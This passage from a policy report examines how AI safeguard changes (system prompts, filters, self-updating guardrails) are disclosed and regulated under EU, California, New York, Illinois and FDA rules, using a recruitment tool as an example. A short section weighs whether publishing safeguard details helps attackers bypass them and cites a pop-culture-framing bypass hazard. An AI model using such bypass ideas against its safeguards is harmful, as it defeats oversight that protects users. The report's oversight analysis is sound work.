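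A hash covers only the files used to calculate it, which don't include a filter that the host runs separately. Customers also can't inspect the host's computers, so they have to trust that the hashed files are the ones producing the answers.

Companies could extend the method to safeguards. With each update, a company would publish one hash covering the prompts, rules, thresholds and filter models in force, and keep the files private. If a court or regulator later demanded the files, anyone could recalculate the hash from them and check that the company had not altered them. The company should add random data before calculating the hash, because an attacker could otherwise guess a simple setting by trying every possibility. The hash would show which safeguard version the company had recorded, and the change log and policy card would explain that version.

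### Attackers and overloaded readers

Detailed disclosure can help people evade a safeguard. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that critics once made the same argument against open-source software. Publishing the code led more people to look for flaws, and developers repaired them sooner. They recommend publishing a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, but sharing attack prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing safeguards only with trusted parties.

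The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing, because anyone can repair open-source code but only the company that runs a private filter can repair it. Even a general description of a flaw can be useful to an attacker. From the title of the health chatbot's hazard, "Model safety bypass via social/pop-culture framing", attackers could get an idea to try on every other medical chatbot. Software companies often delay publication until others have had time to fix the same flaw, and AI companies could do the same.

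This objection is a weak reason not to publish dated notices or name the tested snapshot. Attackers can find a loosened filter by sending it requests, but a business customer that isn't looking for changes may never notice.

Too much information is also a problem. Fable 5's system card disclosed the model's hidden limits on AI research at launch, but the card was 319 pages long. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 test results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the reports lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The same model could appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers could seldom check one report against another.

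Publishing more reports of this quality would not help much. Reuel and colleagues instead put results in a common format, flag missing information, and offer separate views for researchers and policymakers. Readers can trace a general claim to the specific test behind it. Change logs could work similarly. A retailer's software could read every entry and alert staff only to changes that affect hiring, which would make even daily updates manageable.

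### When the law requires an updated report

Four sets of rules deal with safety reports for the most powerful models, but they differ in how clearly they cover a change to safeguards alone.

| Rules | Operative words | Does a prompt or filter change meet them? | Who gets the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined" | Yes, if it seriously weakens protection against a systemic risk | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
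| California's SB 53 | "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | Probably not, unless the developer's own criteria include it | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same words as California | Probably not, but the state could adopt rules on this | The public |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | A "new or substantially modified frontier model", in a law firm's summary | Probably not; auditors will later review compliance | The public |

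### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary. Developers that don't sign may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

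The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. In the report, the signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety measures and include the system prompt.

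Measure 7.6 requires an update when the signatory has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined". Its examples include new capabilities, access to more tools, serious incidents and near misses. A weaker filter is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Code elsewhere gives filtering model inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. If a company justified its model by citing a strong biology filter and then substantially weakened that filter, the justification would no longer hold.

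A change to safeguards alone can require an update to the report, depending on its effect. Adding a line about election advice to the prompt wouldn't normally affect systemic risk. Tightening a filter wouldn't undermine the justification either, but the attack that led to the change might count as a near miss and so require an update.

"Materially" leaves companies plenty of room for judgement, particularly if a filter weakens through many small steps. Companies can be more precise under Measure 7.2 of the Code, which requires a signatory to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. A company could write that the justification fails if its biology filter misses more than 2% of a specified test set. If the miss rate rose to 6%, an update would clearly be required, because Measure 7.6 makes the occurrence of a listed condition a ground for one.

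If "a deliberate change to a model" triggers the new report, the company must finish the report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the Code as requiring this process before a significant update to an existing model. It is less clear whether adding a new filter counts as changing the "model". The Code's glossary suggests that it does, since the versions of a model can include ones "with different safety and/or security mitigations".

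Even on that view, a rule that a guardrail adds automatically may not count as a "deliberate" change. The company would then only have to update its report within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. It could therefore get more time because it had left the decision to software, and the drafters can hardly have intended that. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently, and that taskforce would be a good place to settle the question.

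Signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a change log, a version number and the date. They can skip this report if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. A company that changed only its filters might claim this exemption, even though a filter can determine which of a model's capabilities users can reach. The AI Office could then have an outdated description of the safeguards, and even an outdated system prompt, unless the change was serious enough to require an update under the general rule.

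The public sees less, because signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards. They must keep a detailed, current description of those safeguards for the AI Office and retain it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A separate part of the Code, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, commits developers of all general-purpose models to keeping their model documentation up to date.

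### California

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

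SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Its definition of a frontier model focuses on training, and the computing power it counts includes that used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Editing a prompt involves no training, so the more natural reading is that the term covers changes to the model itself and that an ordinary prompt or filter update does not require a new report.

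Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, partly decide for themselves which model changes require disclosure. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". If a company's framework counts removing a biology filter as a substantial modification, the company has to publish a report when it removes one. If the framework counts only retraining, customers can at least see that and ask for contracts that require notice of other changes. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so their customers may not know how they decide.

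Two other duties could apply to safeguards. A large developer must follow its published framework, and when it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. If the framework promises a classifier for questions about biological weapons, for example, the developer couldn't switch the classifier off without either breaking the framework or publishing a new one.

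SB 53 also prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. A later change to a filter does not retroactively make an accurate system card false. But a company would take a legal risk if it abandoned the safeguard that produced the card's results and kept citing those results to customers.

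This protection covers only catastrophic risks, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. It doesn't cover misleading claims about sycophancy or election advice. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

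### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment added a transparency report that mirrors California's. Large developers must likewise describe how they decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

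New York has a better chance of settling what "substantially modified" means. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office can adopt rules to implement the Act. The office could decide, for example, that withdrawing a safeguard against catastrophic risk counts as a substantial modification. It could use Abraham and Bucknall's triggers as a starting point.

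Illinois uses nearly the same test for a new report and also requires outside audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer met its obligations and assesses its internal controls. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published.

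Under Illinois's frontier AI safety law, an auditor could compare a developer's published framework with its internal records of prompt and filter changes. If the developer promised to report removing a safeguard but removed one without doing so, the records should show it. But the audit only measures compliance with the law and the framework, so if the framework doesn't cover filters, the auditor has little basis for objecting to changes in them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's disclosure duty begins in January 2027, a year before its requirements for frameworks and audits.

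None of these reporting requirements would have covered the recruitment tool's career-gap rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. California's definition also covers only those who train a frontier model, and the EU Code's safety chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk. The developer of the recruitment tool's underlying model might have to publish reports under all of these requirements, but it had changed nothing and had no reason to know about the career-gap rule.

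## When a safeguard change requires a new EU conformity assessment

The EU AI Act covers the recruitment tool under its rules for high-risk systems, not its reporting rules for the most powerful models. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, grade students, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain products. Before marketing a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

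A chatbot sold for general use is normally not high-risk, so Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology filter without a conformity assessment. A safeguard change may require a new assessment when a company has built such a model into a product for hiring, credit or another listed use. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, so no court or regulator has yet had to decide which safeguard changes are substantial enough to require a new assessment.

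### Who carries out the assessment

The requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and security. For recruitment and most other listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the steps. The provider verifies its quality management system, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and later monitoring match that documentation.

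Some systems need a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to assess and certify products. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, can avoid using one only if they have fully applied official European technical standards or the Commission's substitute for them. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one of those standards as published, on quality management, and the rest as still under development. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product.

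If a notified body has certified a biometric system, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance, and about any such change it discovers later. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The recruitment tool's provider makes that decision alone, and the self-assessment procedure does not require it to report the change to anyone first.

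### The test in the Act

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after marketing, that meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

The definition covers changes to the system, which includes a guardrail sold as part of the recruitment tool. A provider therefore can't avoid the test by pointing out that the model's weights are unchanged, though a developer might be able to use that argument under California's law.

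Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the existing customer uses the modified system. A change to the retailer's copy of the recruitment tool can therefore require a new assessment. Under the same article, changes to systems that "continue to learn" after marketing, and to their performance, are not substantial if the provider predetermined those changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

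The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a guardrail that writes new rules into its memory, even though its weights stay fixed. The recital also adds a condition that Article 43(4) leaves implicit: the provider must have assessed the changes as well as predetermined them.

Annex IV requires the provider's documentation to describe in detail the predetermined changes, the system's resulting performance, and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. The documentation must also include signed and dated test reports that cover those changes. Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers about the changes in the instructions for use, so the retailer should at least be able to read there that its guardrail can learn new rules.

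Article 15 separately requires providers of learning systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The recruitment tool has such a feedback loop. Recruiters' complaints about blocked comments become rules that shape the next comments they see, but recruiters rarely complain about a ranking that is too low, because they may never open the application. The provider could correct for this by having staff review a sample of low-ranked applications. It must provide this kind of protection even if every rule the guardrail learns is a predetermined change.

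### The older test for products

The Act's drafters took the idea of a substantial modification from EU product safety law. The Commission explains that law in its Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on the rules for everything from toys to machinery. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, summarises the handbook's criteria. A changed product counts as new if:

- the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
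- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and
- someone makes the changed product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

The Blue Guide applies a similar test to software, letting companies treat updates as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. If the AI Act works the same way, the provider of the recruitment tool could replace the tool's guardrail without repeating every test of, say, its logging.

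The Blue Guide's test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the risk, whereas the AI Act's test is whether it affects compliance, which could literally include an improvement. A provider that made a filter more accurate might then need a new assessment, even though the change made the product safer. Recital 128 says that the Act follows the "commonly established notion" of substantial modification, which supports the narrower reading that a pure improvement doesn't count.

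### Five changes to the recruitment tool

Suppose the software company assessed its tool with one guardrail, one system prompt and one filter threshold, and made no plans for changing them. The likely results below are interpretations of the Act, because no official guidance covers these cases.

| Change | Likely to be substantial? | What could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A tightened filter | Usually not | The filter starts removing information that some applicants need for a fair ranking |
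| A loosened threshold | Yes, if more protected information reaches the model | The provider tested the new setting in the initial assessment |
| A rewritten system prompt | Depends on the new instructions | A new purpose makes it substantial; a correction to the layout doesn't |
| A replaced guardrail | Often | The provider planned the replacement and set the tests it had to pass |
| The learned rule on career gaps | Yes | The provider had validly predetermined changes of this kind |

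Tightening a filter can do harm. If the company set a filter to delete every reference to disability before the model read an application, it would keep some health information out of the ranking, but it could also delete an applicant's five years of work for a disability charity, making her look less experienced than she is. The provider has to check how the change affects accuracy for particular groups, whether it tightens or loosens the filter.

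A provider can reduce later work by testing several threshold settings at the start. If it shows that the tool meets the requirements at every setting from 0.6 to 0.8, moving from 0.7 to 0.8 is a foreseen change, but moving to 0.9 is not. Schnurr describes a similar case in which a retailer's staff use the vendor's settings to adjust scoring weights and lower the cut-off for a shortlist. The system's risks may change even though its code has not. A customer that makes a substantial change may itself become the provider.

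A system prompt can change what the product is for. In Schnurr's main recruitment example, a retailer buys a tool for ranking outside applicants to entry-level jobs, then uses it to evaluate its own employees for promotion. The retailer also adds attendance records, performance reviews and a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. A prompt that told the tool to assess employees for promotion could be a substantial modification even without the other changes, because the Act lists promotion as a separate high-risk use.

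Replacing a guardrail can affect compliance even if the new one has the same miss rate, because it may miss different requests. Recital 128 gives a change of "software architecture" as an example of one that may affect compliance. Schnurr discusses a vendor whose switch to a newer underlying model significantly affects accuracy. He thinks the need for a new assessment depends on whether the initial one anticipated such an update, and the same reasoning would apply to a guardrail.

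The learned career-gap rule does not change the tool's purpose, so the question is whether it affects compliance. The high-risk requirements oblige the provider to identify risks to fundamental rights and keep the remaining risk acceptable, though they do not simply ban unfair rankings. One of the provider's measures for meeting this obligation was a rule against using information about pregnancy. The career-gap rule made that measure partly ineffective, which is a strong argument that compliance was affected.

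A provider must complete the assessment before it markets a system or puts it into service, but the learned rule takes effect as soon as the guardrail adopts it. The retailer would therefore be using an unassessed system before anyone noticed the substantial modification. To prevent this, the software has to hold back any rule that falls outside the approved changes until a person has reviewed it. The logs required by Article 12 can help people identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification.

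Trying a new version on a few customers doesn't necessarily avoid the test either. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr points out that an A/B test inside an existing high-risk product could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act does let providers run real-world tests, but it requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved, which is a lot of preparation for testing a new filter setting.

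### Can a provider predetermine changes it has not seen?

LiSA can draft new rules every night from user reports. Nobody can list those rules in advance, so a strict requirement to describe the content of each change would exclude almost every self-updating safeguard from the exception, even though the exception exists for systems that adapt automatically. The dispute is over what a provider must specify at the start if it cannot specify the content.

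On a *process reading*, the provider predetermines how the safeguard updates itself. The provider might write in the documentation: "The guardrail may adopt an 'allow' rule after five supporting reports, if the rule does not newly allow any harmful request in the regression set." Adopting any rule that met these conditions would then be a predetermined change.

Under a *behaviour reading*, the provider predetermines what the system may do after any update. The provider might write: "Two applicants who differ only in a career break must be ranked no more than two places apart. No learned rule may affect the use of information about health, pregnancy or family leave."

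The career-gap rule could pass the process version, because the regression set may contain no applicants with career gaps, but it fails the behaviour version once someone compares two such applicants.

The process reading has some support in the text. The recital recognises that a learning system adapts automatically, and Annex IV requires the provider to describe the technical solutions that keep the system compliant, which could include evidence thresholds, automatic tests and a way to restore the previous version. This reading is also more practical, since a guardrail supplier can describe its updating method once and sell the same product to many customers.

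If describing an updating method were enough to make its results "predetermined", almost any change could qualify. LiSA's method, for example, could in principle generate a rule that cancels the tool's most important protection. Article 43(4) refers to predetermined *changes* "to the high-risk AI system and its performance", and a description of the method does not by itself specify those changes or commit the provider to anything about the system's performance.

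The behaviour reading fits those words better. It also gives the provider something to test, and Annex IV requires test reports on predetermined changes. Article 9 already requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Schnurr likewise concludes that changes from continuous learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because larger changes could create new risks.

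But limits on behaviour protect people only if somebody thought to measure the effects on them. A provider that set limits for men and women, but none for people returning from parental leave, could miss the harm in the recruitment example. Limits can also be so wide that they exclude very little. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broader assessment means fewer later changes need a new one, but the provider has to show compliance across the whole range it claims, including at the worst permitted setting.

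Together, the provisions seem to require the provider to describe the kinds of change it expects, set limits on the resulting performance, and explain how it will keep the system within those limits. The provider doesn't need to know the wording of each future rule. Describing the updating process without setting limits on behaviour is probably not enough, although a court could interpret "pre-determined" more broadly.

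Limits on behaviour would also help when copies of a tool diverge after sale, a problem the Act's drafters may not have considered. If 200 retailers buy the recruitment tool and each copy learns from its own recruiters, the provider soon has 200 different guardrails under one conformity assessment. It could not sensibly assess every rule in every copy, but it could test every copy each night with the same paired applicants and suspend any copy that exceeded the limits.

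The exception for learning systems doesn't apply to changes that people make by hand. For these, the provider relies on the definition, which excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned. "Foreseen" is looser than "pre-determined", but it would be odd if a company could exempt all future edits by writing that it foresaw editing the prompt. The sensible approach is to describe the permitted edits and test their effects, as for automatic changes. The US has its own scheme for approving changes to medical devices in advance, the predetermined change control plan.

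### Small changes that add up

In the earlier example, a guardrail's miss rate rises from 2% to 6% over ten equal updates. A provider that compares each update only with the previous version may never find a substantial modification.

The definition depends on what the provider foresaw in the *initial* conformity assessment, so the natural baseline is the system as first assessed. If that assessment allowed a miss rate of up to 3%, the third update exceeds the limit by taking the rate to 3.2%. If the provider had never set a limit, it would be hard to say which of the ten updates required a new assessment.

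Even if the approved limit is a specific figure, a provider can't distinguish 3% from 3.2% with a test set of only 100 harmful requests. It would need a far larger set or an internal limit well below the approved one.

Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider a backstop under which providers would periodically check whether a series of smaller updates, none substantial alone, had together become substantial. He says regulators should weigh this against the extra work for companies, and he opposes any definition so broad that it would discourage providers from improving their systems. His paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research organisation that received support or input for the project from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper states that those members bear no responsibility for its contents.

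For a guardrail that updates nightly, a limit on cumulative change would work better than a periodic check.

### Changes within the limits

Some changes are too small to require a new assessment but still matter a great deal to the people they affect. For example, the provider's assessment might allow the share of applicants shortlisted from any group to vary by up to five percentage points. If a learned rule then lowers that share from 20% to 16% among 1,000 applicants who have taken a career break, the change stays within the limit, but 40 fewer of them get an interview.

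The provider does not need a new conformity assessment for this change, but it must still manage risks throughout the system's life. If it has reason to think the system no longer complies, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Under the exception in Article 43(4), the change does not count as a substantial modification, but it may still be unfair, and a rejected applicant may still have a claim under discrimination law.

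The applicants are also unlikely to hear about the change. The Act requires the provider to describe predetermined changes to the deployer, but the description can be quite general. A retailer might know that shortlisting rates can move by five points without knowing that they moved last night or which applicants were affected. Providers could reduce this problem by setting tighter limits for the groups most at risk and by notifying deployers when a change uses up a large part of the permitted range.

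### One vendor's update and three other systems

The Act's test applies to one system at a time, but hospitals and companies often connect several. As an example of this difficulty, Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment.

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery | Nothing from the other three |
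| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | A's risk rating |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates | A's risk class, which sets how easily the alarm goes off |
| D | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of the chance of deterioration |

The vendor of system A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and its accuracy improves for elderly people. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification of A.

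But B and C were validated with A's old scores. If an 80-year-old whom A used to class as high-risk now falls into a lower class, C applies a looser alarm threshold, which its vendor chose to spare staff false alarms about healthier patients. The alarm may go off later or not at all, and D may recommend an earlier discharge. C is now less safe for this patient, even though nobody has changed it and A has become more accurate.

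Schnurr uses the case to ask whether there is a substantial modification and, if so, where it is and who should be responsible for it. Article 15 of the Act partly answers this by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. C's vendor therefore had some duty to prepare for changes in the scores C receives, and could have made C reject scores from any version of A the vendor had not tested. That duty is much easier to meet if A's vendor announces the update beforehand, but Schnurr finds little in the Act about how companies should notify one another of changes.

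The recruitment tool has the same structure on a smaller scale. A guardrail supplier might release an update that improves its own test results and stays within its own plan but changes which comments reach the ranking model. The hospital and the software company would both learn more from testing the connected systems together than from reading each vendor's certificate.

### Guidance on software updates

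Schnurr proposes that the Commission's guidance sort changes by where they occur, with separate categories for changes to the model, safeguards, the wider system and organisational matters such as human oversight arrangements. The safeguard category would include reconfigured input and output filters, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds. Revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities would count as changes to the wider system.

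A separate category would stop companies from treating filters as mere settings, but it wouldn't establish which changes are substantial. Schnurr therefore also wants general criteria, examples of changes that are and aren't substantial, and, where feasible, numerical thresholds.

Article 96 already requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but sets no deadline for them. The 1 August 2027 deadline in the amended text (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*) applies to separate guidelines on overlaps between the Act and product laws. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In June, Schnurr still described the guidance on substantial modification as forthcoming, and the Commission appears not to have published it by early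 December.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, is a useful model. Its definition of a substantial modification closely resembles the AI Act's, and a substantially modified product must also go through conformity assessment again, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Commission's guidance on the Act contains 67 practical examples and is not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

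According to the law firm Linklaters, the draft version calls for a case-by-case assessment of the product's purpose, its compliance and the change in its risks. The draft's questions for software updates include whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. Under the final version, updates that neither alter the purpose nor introduce new security risks will usually not be substantial, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard. Even a security update can still count as substantial.

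That last point carries over well to AI safeguards, where a company may present a stricter filter as an obvious improvement. The questions can be adapted too:

- Does the update allow a kind of harmful request or unfair decision that the old version prevented?
- Does it affect a group of people whom the earlier tests did not cover?
- Does it make a known failure more frequent or more serious?

If the answer to all three is no, the update looks like maintenance. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, welcomed the final guidance for reducing the risk that routine security fixes cause disproportionate work. AI companies will reasonably want similar assurances, because a provider that fears a new assessment may leave a known gap unfixed. The Cyber Resilience Act concerns only cybersecurity, though, and a cybersecurity test would not reveal that a secure, properly functioning hiring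 tool had begun to disadvantage mothers. Schnurr recommends using the Act's method but not its thresholds.

### When the rules apply

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research reports that late technical standards were one reason.

| Type of system | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
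| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until it undergoes "significant changes" in its design. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. If the software company starts selling the recruitment tool in 2026, a safeguard change in 2028 could therefore bring the tool under the high-risk rules for the first time. The company would have no initial conformity assessment to show that it had foreseen the change. The company would be wise to document and test its expected changes now, while it can set the limits without pressure.

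Medical devices were a contested part of the amendment. The European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the laws for each type of product, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules in parallel. The Council prevailed, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. In the amended text, the EU's two medical-device regulations remain in Section A of Annex I, the list of product laws to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. An AI device that needs a notified body's assessment under device law must therefore also meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says that manufacturers will still go through a single integrated procedure.

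A new provision requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the corresponding AI Act requirements. The provision covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 43, so the duty to reassess a substantially modified system would apparently remain.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, which would move the device regulations to Section B of the same annex, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices by default, though the Commission could introduce particular ones through further legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the question of how the device laws fit with the AI Act to be settled mainly through the revision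 of the device laws. Until the EU adopts such a change, a manufacturer that plans to update a device's AI after August 2028 has to consider both the AI Act's test and device law's rules on modifying a device.

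## How medical-device regulators approve changes in advance

In the United States, a medical-device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats these plans as the most developed point of comparison for the AI Act's exception for predetermined changes. They could also be a model for safeguards that update themselves.

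### Devices that keep learning

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. High-risk devices need the agency's premarket approval. Many others go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After either procedure, a significant change generally requires a new application.

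Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer must apply again for each significant improvement to a device or leave the device as it is. That works for a hip implant, but software that reads X-rays might improve every time its manufacturer retrains it on new images.

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that introduced the idea of a change control plan and asked the public 18 questions about it. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan, but the plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA may set performance requirements and may require particular labelling and notice if the device does not work as the plan intended. The law covers all devices, with or without AI.

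The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Both versions recommend the same three parts for a plan. Neither version is binding, and the plans are optional. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August version also covers labelling, quality systems and when a change still needs a new application.

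### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) illustrates the parts of such a plan with invented devices. One is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

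The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. For the monitor, the manufacturer promises significantly fewer false alarms, while sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include improving measured performance, accepting the same input from new sources, such as another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients on whom the manufacturer previously had too little data.

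The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the model's developers. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change.

In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. The manufacturer also considers how one change affects another and what happens if it makes all of them.

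Under the guidance, manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This partly guards against "bio-creep", the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. Suppose the original monitor detects 80% of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of five percentage points in each comparison. Retraining raises the figure to 90%, and three later updates lower it to 86%, 82% and 78%. Each update passes because it is within five points of the previous version and above 75%, yet the monitor ends up 12 points worse than it was at its best. A careful manufacturer would also compare each version with the best one so far.

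Section 515C also limits drift from one company's device to the next. To show that its device is equivalent to the monitor, a competitor must compare it with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. The changed monitor can serve as the comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

### Automatic and local updates

The manufacturer must say whether each update will be manual or automatic. An update is manual if any step needs human input, review or a decision, and automatic if the software makes the change itself. The FDA says it "will consider" plans with automatic updates but warns that these updates add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers clearly limit what an automatic update can change.

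The plan should also state whether every device gets the same update. If hospitals will have different versions, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify this. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies.

The recruitment tool's guardrail updates automatically and differently for each customer. In a webinar for manufacturers, transcribed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an official singled out automatic and local updates as subjects to discuss with the agency before applying.

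### Labelling and old results

The label should tell users that the device has an authorised plan for updates and that these may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The manufacturer should not describe updates that the user's version does not yet have. A public summary should cover the planned changes, how the manufacturer will test them and tell users about them, and the required performance. The manufacturer can leave trade secrets out of the summary.

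An appendix to the guidance lists questions for manufacturers, and several would suit AI safeguards well. Can users read the new label before they install an update, and can they decline the update? Will they see the version number next to a result? If the manufacturer still has earlier patients' data, will it run that data through the new version and tell patients whose results would differ in a way that matters? For the recruitment tool, the equivalent of this last step would be re-ranking past applicants after a repair.

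### Departing from the plan

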